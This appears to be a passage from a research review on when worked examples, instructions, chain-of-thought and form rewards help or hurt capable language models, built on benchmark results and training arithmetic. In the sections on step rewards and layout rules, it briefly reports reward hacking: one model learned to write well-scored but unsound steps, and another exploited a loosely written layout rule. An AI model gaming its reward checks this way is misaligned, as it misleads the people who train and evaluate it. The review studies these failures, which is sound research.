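The planning and writing results show the opposite trend from Khan's. One explanation is that a model needs some ability to follow complicated guidance, so very weak models may gain little from it or become confused. Models of middling ability might then benefit most, as Khan suggests. That would fit the weakest model's small gain in SkillsBench, but none of these studies tests enough models on one task to establish it.

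### Procedures that supply missing facts

In SkillsBench, the benefit of skills varied widely by field. Skills raised pass rates by 28.8 points in natural science, but by only 11.6 points in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics and operations research. The agents started from similar pass rates in natural science (42.0%) and mathematics (45.7%), so room for improvement doesn't explain the gap between those two. Li and colleagues think skills help less in fields that models already know well from their training. This fits the teaching research, which uses "expertise" in a narrow sense.

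Many of the most useful Skills supplied facts. In one task, agents had to use river flow records to find places at risk of flooding. Without the Skill, they tried improvised statistical methods and passed 1.9% of the time. The Skill specified the probability distribution that the United States Geological Survey uses, Log-Pearson Type III, and included instructions for fitting it. With it, the pass rate rose to 68.5%. No agent had succeeded at another task, about hedge funds' regulatory filings, but the pass rate also rose to 68.5% with a Skill that covered where to find the filings and how to read them.

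An expert new to a job would need information like this too. A strong statistician may not know which distribution a government agency prefers. Supplying that fact is different from telling the statistician to write numbered steps or reason in a fixed order, so a large gain from a Skill is weak evidence that supervising the form of reasoning helps. Li and colleagues didn't test the facts and the procedure separately. It would be useful to give one group of agents the complete Skill and another only the facts in it.

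Some Skills prescribed a method when the agents already had one that worked. With Skills, average pass rates fell on 13 of the 87 tasks. Li and colleagues compared attempts with and without them and found three recurring problems. Some Skills led agents to use a more elaborate method than the task needed, some replaced a better approach the agent would have chosen itself, and some required a tool that the agent couldn't repair when it failed. These cases resemble the harmful kind of expertise reversal, but the effects were small. The largest drop was 7.4 percentage points, or four of the 54 attempts at a task, so some of the declines may be due to chance.

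Longer guidance also went with smaller gains. Tasks with Skills of ordinary length gained 21.5 points, while the five tasks with the longest documentation gained 0.7. The two groups contained different tasks with different Skills, so length may not be the cause.

If the benefit comes from facts, a strong model should gain little from instructions it writes for itself. Li and colleagues had three agents write their own Skills and then attempt the tasks in a new session. Their pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no Skills at all. The researchers found other causes for the drop when they examined individual attempts, which weakens this evidence. In 10 of the 12 attempts they checked from two of the agents, the agent never opened the Skills. The third agent sometimes spent so much of an attempt writing instructions that it didn't finish the task.

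Gloaguen and colleagues ran a better test of whether missing information matters. They had models write the AGENTS.md files as before, then deleted all the other documentation from the projects. The files now raised success by an average of 2.7 points and helped more than the developers' own files. The models were as strong as before, but the files now contained information that the agents couldn't read elsewhere in the project.

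## Why would guidance hurt a capable model?

When a capable model does worse with worked examples or rules in its prompt, there are at least four possible reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

Guidance could lower a capable model's score for four reasons, each with a different remedy. The first, redundancy, comes from research on people. According to cognitive load theory, guidance that repeats what a learner already knows still takes up mental capacity, so the remedy is to remove it. The second is a mismatch between the solution style in the guidance and the one the model learned in training, which forces the model into a less practised style. A developer could then keep the guidance but rewrite it. Third, the model may apply an instruction more strictly than its author intended, as GPT-5 did when Khan's rules banned outside knowledge, and then the instruction needs correcting.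 Finally, the reasoning may be as good as before, but the grading program can't find the answer, so only the grader needs fixing.

| Explanation | What an experiment should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Redundancy | Correct examples do harm whoever wrote them, and more examples do more harm |
| Mismatch | Examples in an unfamiliar style do harm, but the model's own solutions don't |
| Over-literal obedience | Errors trace back to particular instructions, and following them more closely costs more |
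| Format failure | The loss disappears when a better grader reads the same responses |

### Human-written and self-written examples

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, ran an experiment that separates most of these explanations. They tested three models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Mathstral-7B specializes in mathematical reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a general model that does well on reasoning tests, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a general model with no particular training in reasoning.

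Some prompts contained human-written solutions to GSM8K's 7,500 training problems. Others contained the model's own solutions to those problems, but only ones that had reached the right answer. The researchers picked examples at random and averaged the results of ten runs. For the scores below, they asked the model to restate its final answer as a single number, so that an unusual layout would not count as a mistake.

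| Prompt | Mathstral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| Problem, with "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Eight human-written examples | 73.0% | 86.4% | 79.8% |
| Eight of the model's own solutions | 83.3% | 89.4% | 75.8% |

Human-written examples lowered Mathstral's score by 10.8 points, while its own solutions lowered it by only 0.5. Mismatch therefore explains about 95% of the loss. Redundancy explains very little, because a model's own solutions are at least as redundant as anyone else's. The remaining half point could be due to chance, since a score on about 1,300 problems has a standard error of roughly one point.

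The effect of adding examples is also evidence against redundancy. Mathstral scored 81.6% with one of its own solutions in the prompt and 83.6% with sixteen, so adding more reduced the harm. With human-written examples, it scored 72.2% with one and 72.3% with sixteen. The full drop appeared with the first example, as expected if the problem is style, because one example is enough to demonstrate a style.

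However, "style" here includes both length and wording. GSM8K's human solutions are usually a few terse lines, and a model that copies them may write out less of its working. In an extreme case, Ariel and colleagues found that examples without any reasoning led models to stop reasoning. Rewriting the human solutions in the model's wording, without adding steps, could show whether brevity or unfamiliar wording does the harm, but Pushkin and colleagues didn't make that comparison.

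### When a model's own style is the problem

Llama benefited from guidance, as a novice would be expected to. It gained 12.5 points from the human-written examples and 14.1 points when the researchers began its answer with "Let's think step by step". The same opening added only 2.3 points for each of the other two models.

Llama's weakness was a tendency to answer first and reason afterwards. One problem mixes 10 litres of an orange drink that is two-thirds water with 15 litres of a pineapple drink that is three-fifths water, after a litre of the orange drink has spilled. The mixture contains 6 + 9 = 15 litres of water. Llama opened with "16 liters", reached 15 along the way, subtracted the spilled litre a second time and ended up back at its first answer. Mathstral worked through the steps in order and got 15. (Pushkin and colleagues chose this problem to show the contrast, and Llama reasons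 well on some others.)

Llama's own solutions also made worse examples than the human-written ones, so examples in a model's own style work best only if that style is already good. When Llama wrote the solutions after the step-by-step opening, they raised its score to 82.0% with eight examples and 84.4% with sixteen.

The contrast between Mathstral and Llama looks like an expertise reversal, but Qwen doesn't fit that pattern well. It was the most accurate of the three without help, yet it lost only 2.2 points with human-written examples. The harm may depend on how specialised a model's training was rather than on how accurate it is, but three models are too few to tell. All three are also small models from 2024, and none is a reasoning model in the current sense, so the results may not apply to the strongest systems of 2026.

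### Mistaking format for reasoning

Qwen's score with a single human-written example was 3.0% or 86.9%, depending on how Pushkin and colleagues extracted the answer. The lower figure comes from a program that searched for a number after four hash signs, the layout GSM8K uses. Qwen rarely used that layout after seeing it once, and the program found no valid answer in 96.5% of Qwen's responses. The researchers got the higher figure from the same solutions by asking Qwen to restate its answers.

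With sixteen examples, the program's score rose to 81.1%, while accuracy under the better method fell slightly, from 86.9% to 84.5%. The examples had mostly taught Qwen where to put the hash signs, so a researcher who relied on the program's score would wrongly conclude that they had taught it to solve the problems.

Adding an instruction about the answer format to Qwen's one-example prompt almost eliminated invalid answers, but it lowered accuracy under the better method from 86.9% to 83.4%. Qwen apparently solved more problems when it didn't follow the required layout. The same instruction slightly improved Mathstral and Llama, so this is only weak evidence that a trivial formatting rule can interfere with reasoning.

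### What obedience costs

Coding agents provide clearer evidence that models follow instructions closely, which means they will follow bad ones too. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents used project-specific tools 2.5 times per task when the instruction file mentioned them, and fewer than 0.05 times otherwise.

In the same experiment, agents given redundant guidance did unnecessary work, and the number of tasks they completed didn't change significantly. Eight of the twelve developer-written files included an overview of the project, but the files didn't help agents reach the relevant code any sooner. GPT-5.1 mini even took extra steps to search for the instruction file and reread it, although the text was already in its prompt.

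Following instructions can also save work. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* found that one way of supplying context files reduced unnecessary runs of the full test suite. The study detected no improvement in correctness across three Python projects, but it was too small to rule out effects below 10 to 15 points.

### Strategies that a model can't carry out

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* that the best source of guidance depends on the problem, although Mathstral's results might suggest that it should always be the model's own solutions. They paired human and model solutions to 4,895 competition-style problems and extracted a few general strategies from each solution, such as using symmetry or setting up coordinates.

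They distinguish between usage, which is how often a strategy appears in successful solutions, and executability, which is the chance that a particular model solves a problem when its prompt suggests that strategy. To estimate executability, they usually ran the model three times with the same problem and hint, then calculated:

executability = (1 + number of correct attempts) ÷ (2 + number of attempts)

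Two correct attempts out of three give an estimate of (2 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.6. The added 1 and 2 prevent three lucky or unlucky attempts from producing an estimate of exactly 1 or 0.

People and models tend to use different strategies, especially in geometry. A person might add a line to a diagram to reveal two similar triangles, while a model is more likely to give every point coordinates and solve equations. If a small model gets a short hint based on the human strategy, it still has to work out which line to add and what follows from it, so a strategy that makes a problem easy for a person may be useless to the model.

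Even so, human strategies were not worse overall. Hints about similar triangles or prime factors worked more reliably when they came from human solutions, while hints about coordinates or splitting a problem into cases often worked better when they came from models. Liang and colleagues suggest that human hints help when the hard part is seeing the problem differently, and model hints help when the hard part is carrying out a long series of operations.

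On average, hints from both model and human solutions improved accuracy. Qwen3-14B solved 67.4% of a held-out set of problems without guidance, 67.6% with a worked example, 68.2% with hints from model solutions, and 69.4% with hints from human solutions. It solved 70.2% when a program selected the hints most likely to be executable. Hints may have done better than a full example because they suggest an approach and leave the model free to write the solution in its own way.

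The gap between usage and executability also narrowed in stronger models, from 0.238 for a seven-billion-parameter model to 0.173 for GPT-5.1, where 0 would be a perfect match. How often a strategy is used is still an imperfect guide to whether it will help GPT-5.1, but this mismatch doesn't appear to get worse as models improve.

### Tasks on which thinking aloud does harm

Sometimes requiring a model to reason in writing at all makes it perform worse. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024), Liu and colleagues gave language models tasks that people do worse when they deliberate. In artificial grammar tasks, for example, participants see strings of letters that follow a hidden pattern, then judge whether new strings fit it. People do this fairly well by intuition but worse when they have to explain their reasoning. Models also did worse on these tasks when they reasoned first, according to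 Apsel and Jones's *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists describing faces and learning rules with exceptions among the other tasks where reasoning hurt performance, and notes mixed results elsewhere.

Later work found similar harm on other tasks that involve inferring a pattern. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on nine datasets that require working out a rule from pairs of inputs and outputs. On average, accuracy was 5.1 points higher when the models answered directly than when they used chain-of-thought. The larger models sometimes did about equally well either way.

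Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave models records of games with hidden rules. In one version of chess, a piece might move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. On one of the hidden chess rules, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55% to 65% of the time, while their reasoning counterparts were right less than 25% of the time. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the DeepSeek reasoning model had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3.

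Jin and colleagues explain the harm with a simple mathematical model in which each step of reasoning changes the error in the model's current belief:

new error = (1 − weight × relevance) × old error − weight × random slip

Each reasoning step has a weight, which is how far it changes the model's belief, and a relevance between −1 and 1, which is how well it addresses the real question. Ignoring random slips, a step with weight 0.5 and relevance 1 halves the error in the belief. If a step with the same weight addresses a misleading question and has relevance −0.5, the error grows by a quarter. Long reasoning therefore gives a model more chances to reduce its error or increase it.

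*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports a finding by Wu and colleagues that the best length for a chain of thought shrinks as models become more capable. A fixed minimum length would then burden the strongest models most, which is a reason to be wary of requiring one.

But on some of these tasks, more guidance helped. Jin and colleagues improved accuracy by giving more structure to how models broke a problem down, solved the parts and summarised the result. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning was associated with failure on questions about what other people think or believe. Models often worked backwards from the multiple-choice options to justify one of them, and they did better when made to reason first and then match their conclusion to an option. A reasoning model can therefore benefit from a prescribed order when its usual approach suits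 the task badly, much as Llama did.

Chain-of-thought reasoning does not always hurt models on tasks that don't need it. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) tested preregistered predictions. It found no significant loss from chain-of-thought reasoning in any of six comparisons on tasks that in theory require no step-by-step computation.

Apsel and Jones also found a limit to the human parallel. They tested models for implicit bias, for example by having them pair words about careers and families with men's or women's names. A score of 1 means every pairing follows the stereotype, and 0 means no bias. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1's average score across fifteen stereotypes fell from 0.589 to 0.181.

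If reasoning disrupted learned associations in general, it should also have weakened harmless ones. For example, "cause" is a neutral word that tends to appear near bad things, and "restore" tends to appear near good ones. Reasoning made no significant difference to such associations. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning may instead have brought in values from the models' safety training, which has no counterpart in the artificial grammar experiments.

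### What might correspond to working memory

The human explanation for redundancy relies on the limits of working memory. A language model has no exact equivalent of these limits, since its prompt can hold many pages and all of the text remains available as it writes. Researchers have found two possible substitutes.

One reason is that written reasoning puts more text between the examples and the answer. Zheng and colleagues had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number between seeing the examples and answering. Accuracy generally fell as this filler got longer. Moving a model's reasoning in front of the examples improved accuracy substantially. Distance can't be the only cause, though, because on two of the collections real reasoning did more harm than filler. The models also had trouble stating the right pattern in words.

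The other is attention, which is how a model weighs earlier text when it produces the next piece. The weights add up to 1, so giving more to one part leaves less for the rest. *The Deterministic Horizon* attributes errors in long reasoning to limited attention capacity. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, measured attention in a driving model that takes in images and text. When the model reasoned in writing before choosing a direction, 18% of its attention went to the images and 47% to text it had already generated. When it chose first, 30% went to the images. These shares are only a rough guide to what influenced the decision.

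Neither substitute makes a large amount of text harmful in itself, since sixteen of Mathstral's own solutions did less harm than one. Wang and colleagues' results look more like overload, since more examples did more damage even though two of the models already knew the style. Those examples were much longer and the problems much harder, so capacity may matter only when a task is already demanding.

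Mismatch also has a human parallel. Skilled Shakespeare readers had trouble with explanatory notes, which Lee and Kalyuga classify as redundancy. But a conflict between two ways of understanding a passage is arguably closer to what happened to Mathstral.

### Guidance while learning and while performing

Most of the teaching experiments measured harm to learning. A prompt can't do this kind of harm to a model, so the closest human parallel is the athletes who performed worse while they had to concentrate on their technique.

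Lin and colleagues compared driving models with the same design at three stages of training. They scored the models' navigation commands using F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both wrong and missed commands. Reasoning before the decision raised the least trained model's score from 63.7 to 68.9, but lowered the scores of the two better-trained models from 70.4 to 69.1 and from 73.5 to 72.1.

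The model's decision depended heavily on its written reasoning. When the researchers replaced that reasoning with text that didn't match the scene, the best-trained model's score fell from 72.1 to 11.8. Flawed reasoning could therefore override a correct perception of the scene. Better-written reasoning raised the score to 73.9, slightly above the score without any written reasoning.

Lin and colleagues then trained a version to decide first and explain afterwards. It scored 74.5, better than the version with no written reasoning. Since an explanation can't change a decision the model has already made, they attribute the gain to training on the explanations. They found a similar pattern with a robot arm, which succeeded on 62.0% of tasks without written reasoning, 67.1% when it reasoned first and 69.2% when it explained afterwards.

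Written reasoning helped the capable driving model during training but slightly hurt its performance when it came just before a decision. This is nearly the opposite of what happened to knowledgeable students, who learned less when they had extra support.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the driving comparison, which is that the versions differed in training as well as output order. But order seems to matter by itself. Two general-purpose video models, which the researchers didn't retrain, scored higher on all three tests of video understanding when they answered before explaining.

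## Does training a model towards a form cost accuracy?

A form trained into a model can do more lasting damage than one requested in a prompt, because it affects everyone who uses the model afterwards. But training also gives the model thousands of attempts to adapt to the form. The loss of accuracy could therefore be larger or smaller than the prompting experiments suggest.

### How a small reward for form can take over

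Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) scores each solution by its distance from the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a developer adds a small bonus for form:

reward = correctness + 0.1 × form

Correctness and form are each scored 1 or 0, and a correct answer counts ten times as much as the right form. Whether the bonus for form matters depends on the other solutions in the group. The table applies the definition to two groups of four solutions, ignoring the small constant that real programs add to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero.

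| Group | Correctness | Form | Reward | Advantage | Advantage without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1.0, 1.1, 0.1, 0 | +0.90, +1.09, −0.90, −1.09 | +0.45, +0.55, −0.45, −0.55 |
| All correct | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.1, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +0.05, +0.05, −0.05, −0.05 |

When two of the four answers are correct, correctness outweighs form. A correct answer in the wrong form still gets +0.90, and a wrong answer in the right form gets −0.90.

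When all four solutions are correct, correctness adds the same amount to every reward and cancels out. Each reward is 0.05 from the average and the standard deviation is also 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. A weight of 0.5 or 0.01 would give the same advantages, because it scales the distances from the average and the standard deviation by the same factor. Training then discourages the two correct solutions with an advantage of −1 about as strongly as the wrong answers in the other group.

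Some developers drop the division, as in a variant called Dr. GRPO, and the weight then matters again. The push towards form in the all-correct group becomes about a tenth of the push towards correctness in the other group, and halving the weight halves the push towards form.

This arithmetic affects strong models most. *VeriGate* gives the chance that all the solutions in a group earn the same correctness reward as pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is the chance of solving the question and G is the size of the group. In groups of sixteen, a model that solves a question 80% of the time gets every solution right in only 3% of groups. At a 97% success rate it does so in 61% of groups, and at 99% in 85%. *VeriGate* describes these groups as mostly harmless, since the model learns nothing from them when only correctness is rewarded. If the developer adds a form reward, only form counts in these groups.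 As a model masters its training problems, a growing share of its updates can therefore depend on form alone.

That doesn't prove that the updates do harm. A model may adopt the form without reasoning any worse, and the pressure then disappears.

The same thing happens when every answer is wrong. Before training, a seven-billion-parameter model in the *VeriGate* experiments got every solution in its group wrong on 42% of the problems in one collection and 79% in a harder one. With a form bonus, it could learn only form from those problems.

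A developer can avoid rewarding wrong answers by giving a reward only when the answer and the form are both right. In the group with two correct answers, only the second solution would then get a reward, and the advantages would be −0.58, +1.73, −0.58 and −0.58. The correct answer in the wrong form would get the same negative advantage as the wrong answers.

### Training a model to reason in one language

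DeepSeek-AI added its language reward, the share of words in the target language, directly to the rest of the reward. When every solution in a group is correct, very small differences in this share can therefore determine the advantages. If two solutions are entirely in English and the other two contain two foreign words in every hundred, the advantages are again +1 and −1.

In DeepSeek-AI's test, the reward lowered coding scores slightly. But the test used a model with seven billion parameters, about a hundredth the size of DeepSeek-R1, so it gives only a rough idea of how much the reward affected the full model's scores.

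Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed comparison in *Language-Adaptive Hint Guidance*. They trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems in several languages and tested them in ten. Their method, LANG, adds temporary hints to a language requirement. The table gives average accuracy for two model sizes, first counting correct answers in any language, then only those where the model also reasoned and answered in the language of the question.

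| Training | 3B model, any language | 3B model, question's language | 7B model, any language | 7B model, question's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 5.6% | 23.8% | 6.0% |
| Rewards for answer and layout | 19.0% | 7.3% | 28.9% | 3.3% |
| The same, plus a language reward | 17.8% | 16.8% | 26.7% | 26.3% |
| LANG | 18.5% | 17.7% | 29.4% | 28.6% |

The language reward lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 1.2 points and the larger one's by 2.2, compared with training that ignored language. Both were still more accurate than before training. The reward made a big difference for users who can't read English, because without it the larger model almost never reasoned correctly in any other language.

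The researchers also tried using the prompt alone to make the model reason in the right language. One method began the model's reasoning with a restatement of the question in its original language. According to the paper's text, this raised the smaller model's language consistency from 23.3% to 85.1% but reduced its accuracy by 11.3%. In the detailed results, however, its average accuracy barely fell, from 15.7% to 15.6%. The 11.3% figure matches the relative drop in Vietnamese alone, from 15.9% to 14.1%. The seven-billion-parameter model's average accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

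### Withdrawing the hints but keeping the language

LANG does withdraw its hints. At the start of training, each problem comes with a complete solution that DeepSeek-R1 wrote and another model translated into the language of the question. The model then sees a shorter and shorter opening section of it:

share of the solution shown = ½ × (1 + cos(π × progress))

The model sees 85% of the solution a quarter of the way through the schedule, 50% at the midpoint, 15% at three-quarters and none at the end. Hints for a set of languages can end early, once enough groups of attempts in those languages contain a success, so the model gets hints for longer in languages where it succeeds less often.

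This resembles fading, the gradual withdrawal of help that teachers use, and the reason is similar. When hints stayed in place throughout training, the model earned more reward during training but did worse on tests without hints. Its answers became longer, mostly through repetition. It had learned to continue solutions it was given rather than produce its own.

The evidence for giving each language its own schedule for hints is weaker. Lowering the threshold, which stopped hints sooner, reduced scores in all three groups of languages. Scores fell most in the languages with the most training data, although the paper describes these languages as benefiting from an early stop.

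LANG gradually withdraws the worked solution, which contains the method as well as the language. It keeps rewarding the required language until the end of training, and when the researchers removed that reward, the reasoning drifted back into English. The results therefore support gradually withdrawing help with the content, but they don't show that a developer can stop rewarding the form. These models also got more than two-thirds of the problems wrong after training, so they were closer to novices than to experts.

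### Stronger models lose less from a prescribed language

The best evidence comes from prompting, and it suggests that prescribing a language for reasoning harms stronger models less, the opposite of what we would expect if the expertise reversal effect applied here. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested eight models on general-knowledge questions in 15 languages. They either asked a model to think in the language of the question or, like Qi and colleagues, wrote the opening words of its reasoning in that language.

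With the opening words in place, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, lost accuracy in 11 of the 15 languages, and its average fell from about 29% to 22%. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, gained accuracy in 9 languages, and its average rose from about 69% to 71%. In Bengali, its rate of reasoning in the right language rose from 1% to 91%, and its accuracy rose from 51% to 62%. The four models that DeepSeek-AI built from Alibaba's Qwen series all lost accuracy, from 8 points for the smallest to less than 1 for the largest, though the 14-billion-parameter model lost more than the 7-billion-parameter one.

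Most models, including the largest, lost accuracy in Swahili and Yoruba, so general ability didn't make up for knowing a language poorly. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, found a large loss when they told a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model to think in Swahili. On school-level mathematics, the model did 90% of its reasoning in Swahili and solved 4.5% of the problems. It solved 35.7% of a harder set, where only 2% of its reasoning was in Swahili. When told to think in Telugu, it also used the language less on the harder problems, and its accuracy rose from 22.9% to 41.9%.

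The two sets contain different problems, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much using Swahili lowered the score. But the second set was harder, which should have lowered the score there. The model evidently had mathematical skill that it could hardly use in Swahili. Unlike a prompt, training can improve a model's command of a language, which may be why the trained models in the LANG comparison lost only a point or two.

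### Strict layouts and weak models

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *SimpleRL-Zoo* that a strict layout reward could do lasting harm, even though layout should affect accuracy less than language does. They applied reinforcement learning to ten base models, from half a billion to 32 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them first. Rigid requirements such as boxing the answer discouraged exploration, lowered the best accuracy a model could reach and often led to needlessly long reasoning.

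Models that were bad at following instructions, notably Llama-3.1-8B, suffered most because many of their correct solutions counted as failures, leaving far fewer successes to learn from. For example, if a model solves a problem 20% of the time but boxes only a quarter of its answers, and the reward requires both, only 5% of its attempts are rewarded. In a group of eight attempts, the number that Zeng and colleagues used, the chance of at least one rewarded attempt drops from 83% to 34%.

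Weak models lost the most accuracy here, even though novices gain from guidance in teaching. A worked example shows a novice what to do, but a layout reward only lowers the score of solutions that lack the layout. A weak model therefore has to find both the method and the layout by chance.

Qwen-2.5-7B followed the layout from the start and still did worse later in training, so early compliance doesn't guarantee that a strict rule is harmless. Zeng and colleagues dropped the layout reward and gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Under this reward, Qwen-2.5-7B's average across several mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 55.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 10.6% to 22.0%.

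Prescribing the form through examples also lowered final accuracy in their experiments. When they first fine-tuned a base model on conventional worked solutions, it improved quickly but explored less during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-AI's contest results show a similar pattern, and in both cases it is unclear whether the style of the examples or their content was responsible.

A separate layout reward may be unnecessary. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) used none, although its grading program looked for the answer only between two markers. The base model already produced the markers most of the time, and the reward for correct answers soon made it do so reliably. A model that rarely used the markers would lose much more reward under the same rule.

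A light layout rule didn't prevent a very large model from becoming highly accurate. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes a trillion-parameter model that earned equal rewards for a correct answer and for putting its reasoning and answer between markers. After one stage of reinforcement learning, it scored 84.2% on the 2026 AIME. It also began to label its steps "Step 1" and "Step 2" without being asked to. The experiment included no run without the layout reward, so a small loss of accuracy could have gone unnoticed. In a separate test, a 104-billion-parameter version learned to exploit a loosely written layout rule, and the researchers had to make the rule stricter.

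### Rewarding the steps instead

A reward for correct steps should be less likely to reduce accuracy than a reward for layout, because it at least concerns the reasoning. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) tested such a reward on grade-school word problems with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, and they mixed it with an outcome reward in different proportions.

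| Weight on steps | Weight on the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% |

Rewarding the steps gave this very weak model a lead of ten points. The low score for the 0.1 mixture may mean the two rewards interfered with each other, but differences between training runs could also explain it, since Hou's two runs with the same layout reward differed by 3.5 points.

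The most accurate model had the least sound reasoning, even though its training rewarded only steps. On 45 problems, 22% of its solutions were logically sound, compared with 40% for the model trained purely on answers and 60% for the best model, a mixture with a weight of 0.9 on steps. Its solutions were also the furthest from the reference in length. These results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that process rewards also made the reasoning more valid.

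The reference solutions also supplied every intermediate number, which gave the process reward more information than a final answer contains. This extra information may explain the gain better than spreading the reward over steps does. But the reward also favored the reference route, because a valid solution with different intermediate numbers would have earned less. A half-billion-parameter model may have produced too few such solutions for this to matter much, but a capable model would produce more.

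Without reference solutions, developers need a process reward model to score the steps. Training a model against one is riskier than using it to choose among finished solutions, as *VeriGate* shows. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 71.1% on grade-school problems when it was trained on outcome rewards, but only 31.2% when the reward was the product of the step scores.

The model learned to write steps that scored well whether or not they were sound. Its step scores climbed during training, but its share of correct answers hardly moved. On one geometry problem, it wrote tidy numbered steps, each with a heading, and reached the wrong answer. Another process reward model, which was not used in training, gave the solutions to a set of hard problems an average score of 0.03, while the scorer used in training gave them 0.51.

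The same replacement barely affected a seven-billion-parameter model, which scored 92.0% instead of 92.3%. The stronger model again lost less, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and the stronger one might have learned similar tricks with more training.

#### Using step scores only when every answer is wrong

*VeriGate* introduces a method of the same name that uses step scores only when every answer in a group is wrong, since the model would then learn nothing from an outcome reward. If the group contains both right and wrong answers, the method trains on the outcome reward alone.

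In those groups, each step's credit is the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps. Three steps scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 would therefore receive 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1. Training compares these totals across the whole group, so a trick that raised every total by the same amount would bring no benefit.

The reward is supposed to measure soundness, but under this rule it still affects form. Ten steps scored 0.5 each give the opening step a total of 5, while twenty steps with the same scores give it 10, so a model could gain by splitting its working into more steps. Multiplying the scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, favours fewer steps instead.

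*VeriGate* reports average improvements of about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one. These are averages of relative gains, which can make small changes look large. Average accuracy rose by 3.0 percentage points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger. About 70% of the larger model's 12% improvement comes from the AIME, where it solved three problems out of 30 instead of two.

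Step rewards don't always help a model that never succeeds. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested two methods that rate steps by how often the model's own continuations succeed (Monte Carlo estimation). On a task that the base model never solved, both still scored zero after about five times as much training as the simpler methods. On an easier version, which the base model solved about 20% of the time, every method learned the task, and one of the step-based methods needed fewer rounds of training. If no continuation ever succeeds, the Monte Carlo methods give every partial solution the same rating. *VeriGate* avoids this problem with a separately trained scorer, which can rate one failed attempt above another.

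### Learning from a teacher that has seen the solution

Developers can also train a model, the student, to imitate a teacher's choices word by word. In one popular version, the teacher is the same model with the correct solution added to its prompt. The student writes its own solution, and at each word, training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. The student should improve because the teacher's probabilities are based on a prompt that includes the correct solution.

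He, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* that a student model with 1.7 billion parameters became less accurate as it moved closer to its teacher. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 14.8% to about 9.4%, and its solutions shrank from roughly 3,900 tokens to 2,500 (tokens are the small pieces of text a model writes). Accuracy also fell for students with four and eight billion parameters.

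The teacher was given the answer, so it didn't need to find a solution and learned nothing useful about how to find one. Having the answer also made it less likely to write words such as "maybe", "wait" and "check". A student that copied this confident style stopped doing the searching and checking it still needed.

He and colleagues then reversed the training to move the student away from the teacher. For each possible next token, they set a target proportional to p² ÷ q, where p is the student's probability and q is the teacher's. If the student would write "wait" 10% of the time and the teacher 5%, the target is about 19%. The student therefore writes hesitation words such as "wait" more often than it did before.

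| Student | Accuracy before | Best accuracy after moving away | Growth in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 14.4% | 41.0% | 5.6 times |
| 4 billion parameters | 23.1% | 67.1% | 3.8 times |
| 8 billion parameters | 27.1% | 73.8% | 3.8 times |

He et al. found that a cap in an earlier method's formula had reversed the method's effect. The method had seemed to show that imitating such a teacher works, but its students were also moving away from their teachers as they improved.

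The solution in the teacher's prompt hardly mattered. When the researchers gave the teacher a solution to an unrelated problem, moving the three students away from the teacher still raised their accuracy, to 40.0%, 60.4% and 71.5%. This suggests that the gain came from a change in how the students reasoned rather than from the solutions' content.

These figures probably overstate how much the method would help a model that already reasons well. The Qwen3 models have a built-in thinking mode, which the researchers kept off throughout, so much of the gain may come from recovering habits the models had already learned. The researchers also chose the best saved version of each student by its score on the same 30 AIME problems, though accuracy also rose on six other tests.

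Longer reasoning wasn't always better, either. When the researchers applied the formula at full strength, all three students' solutions grew until they hit the limit of about 32,000 tokens. By the sixtieth training step, no student finished an answer, and accuracy was zero. A gentler version of the formula gave the best results. In another test, the teacher saw only the final answer. Moving away from that teacher made solutions just as long but raised the smallest student's accuracy by only about two points.

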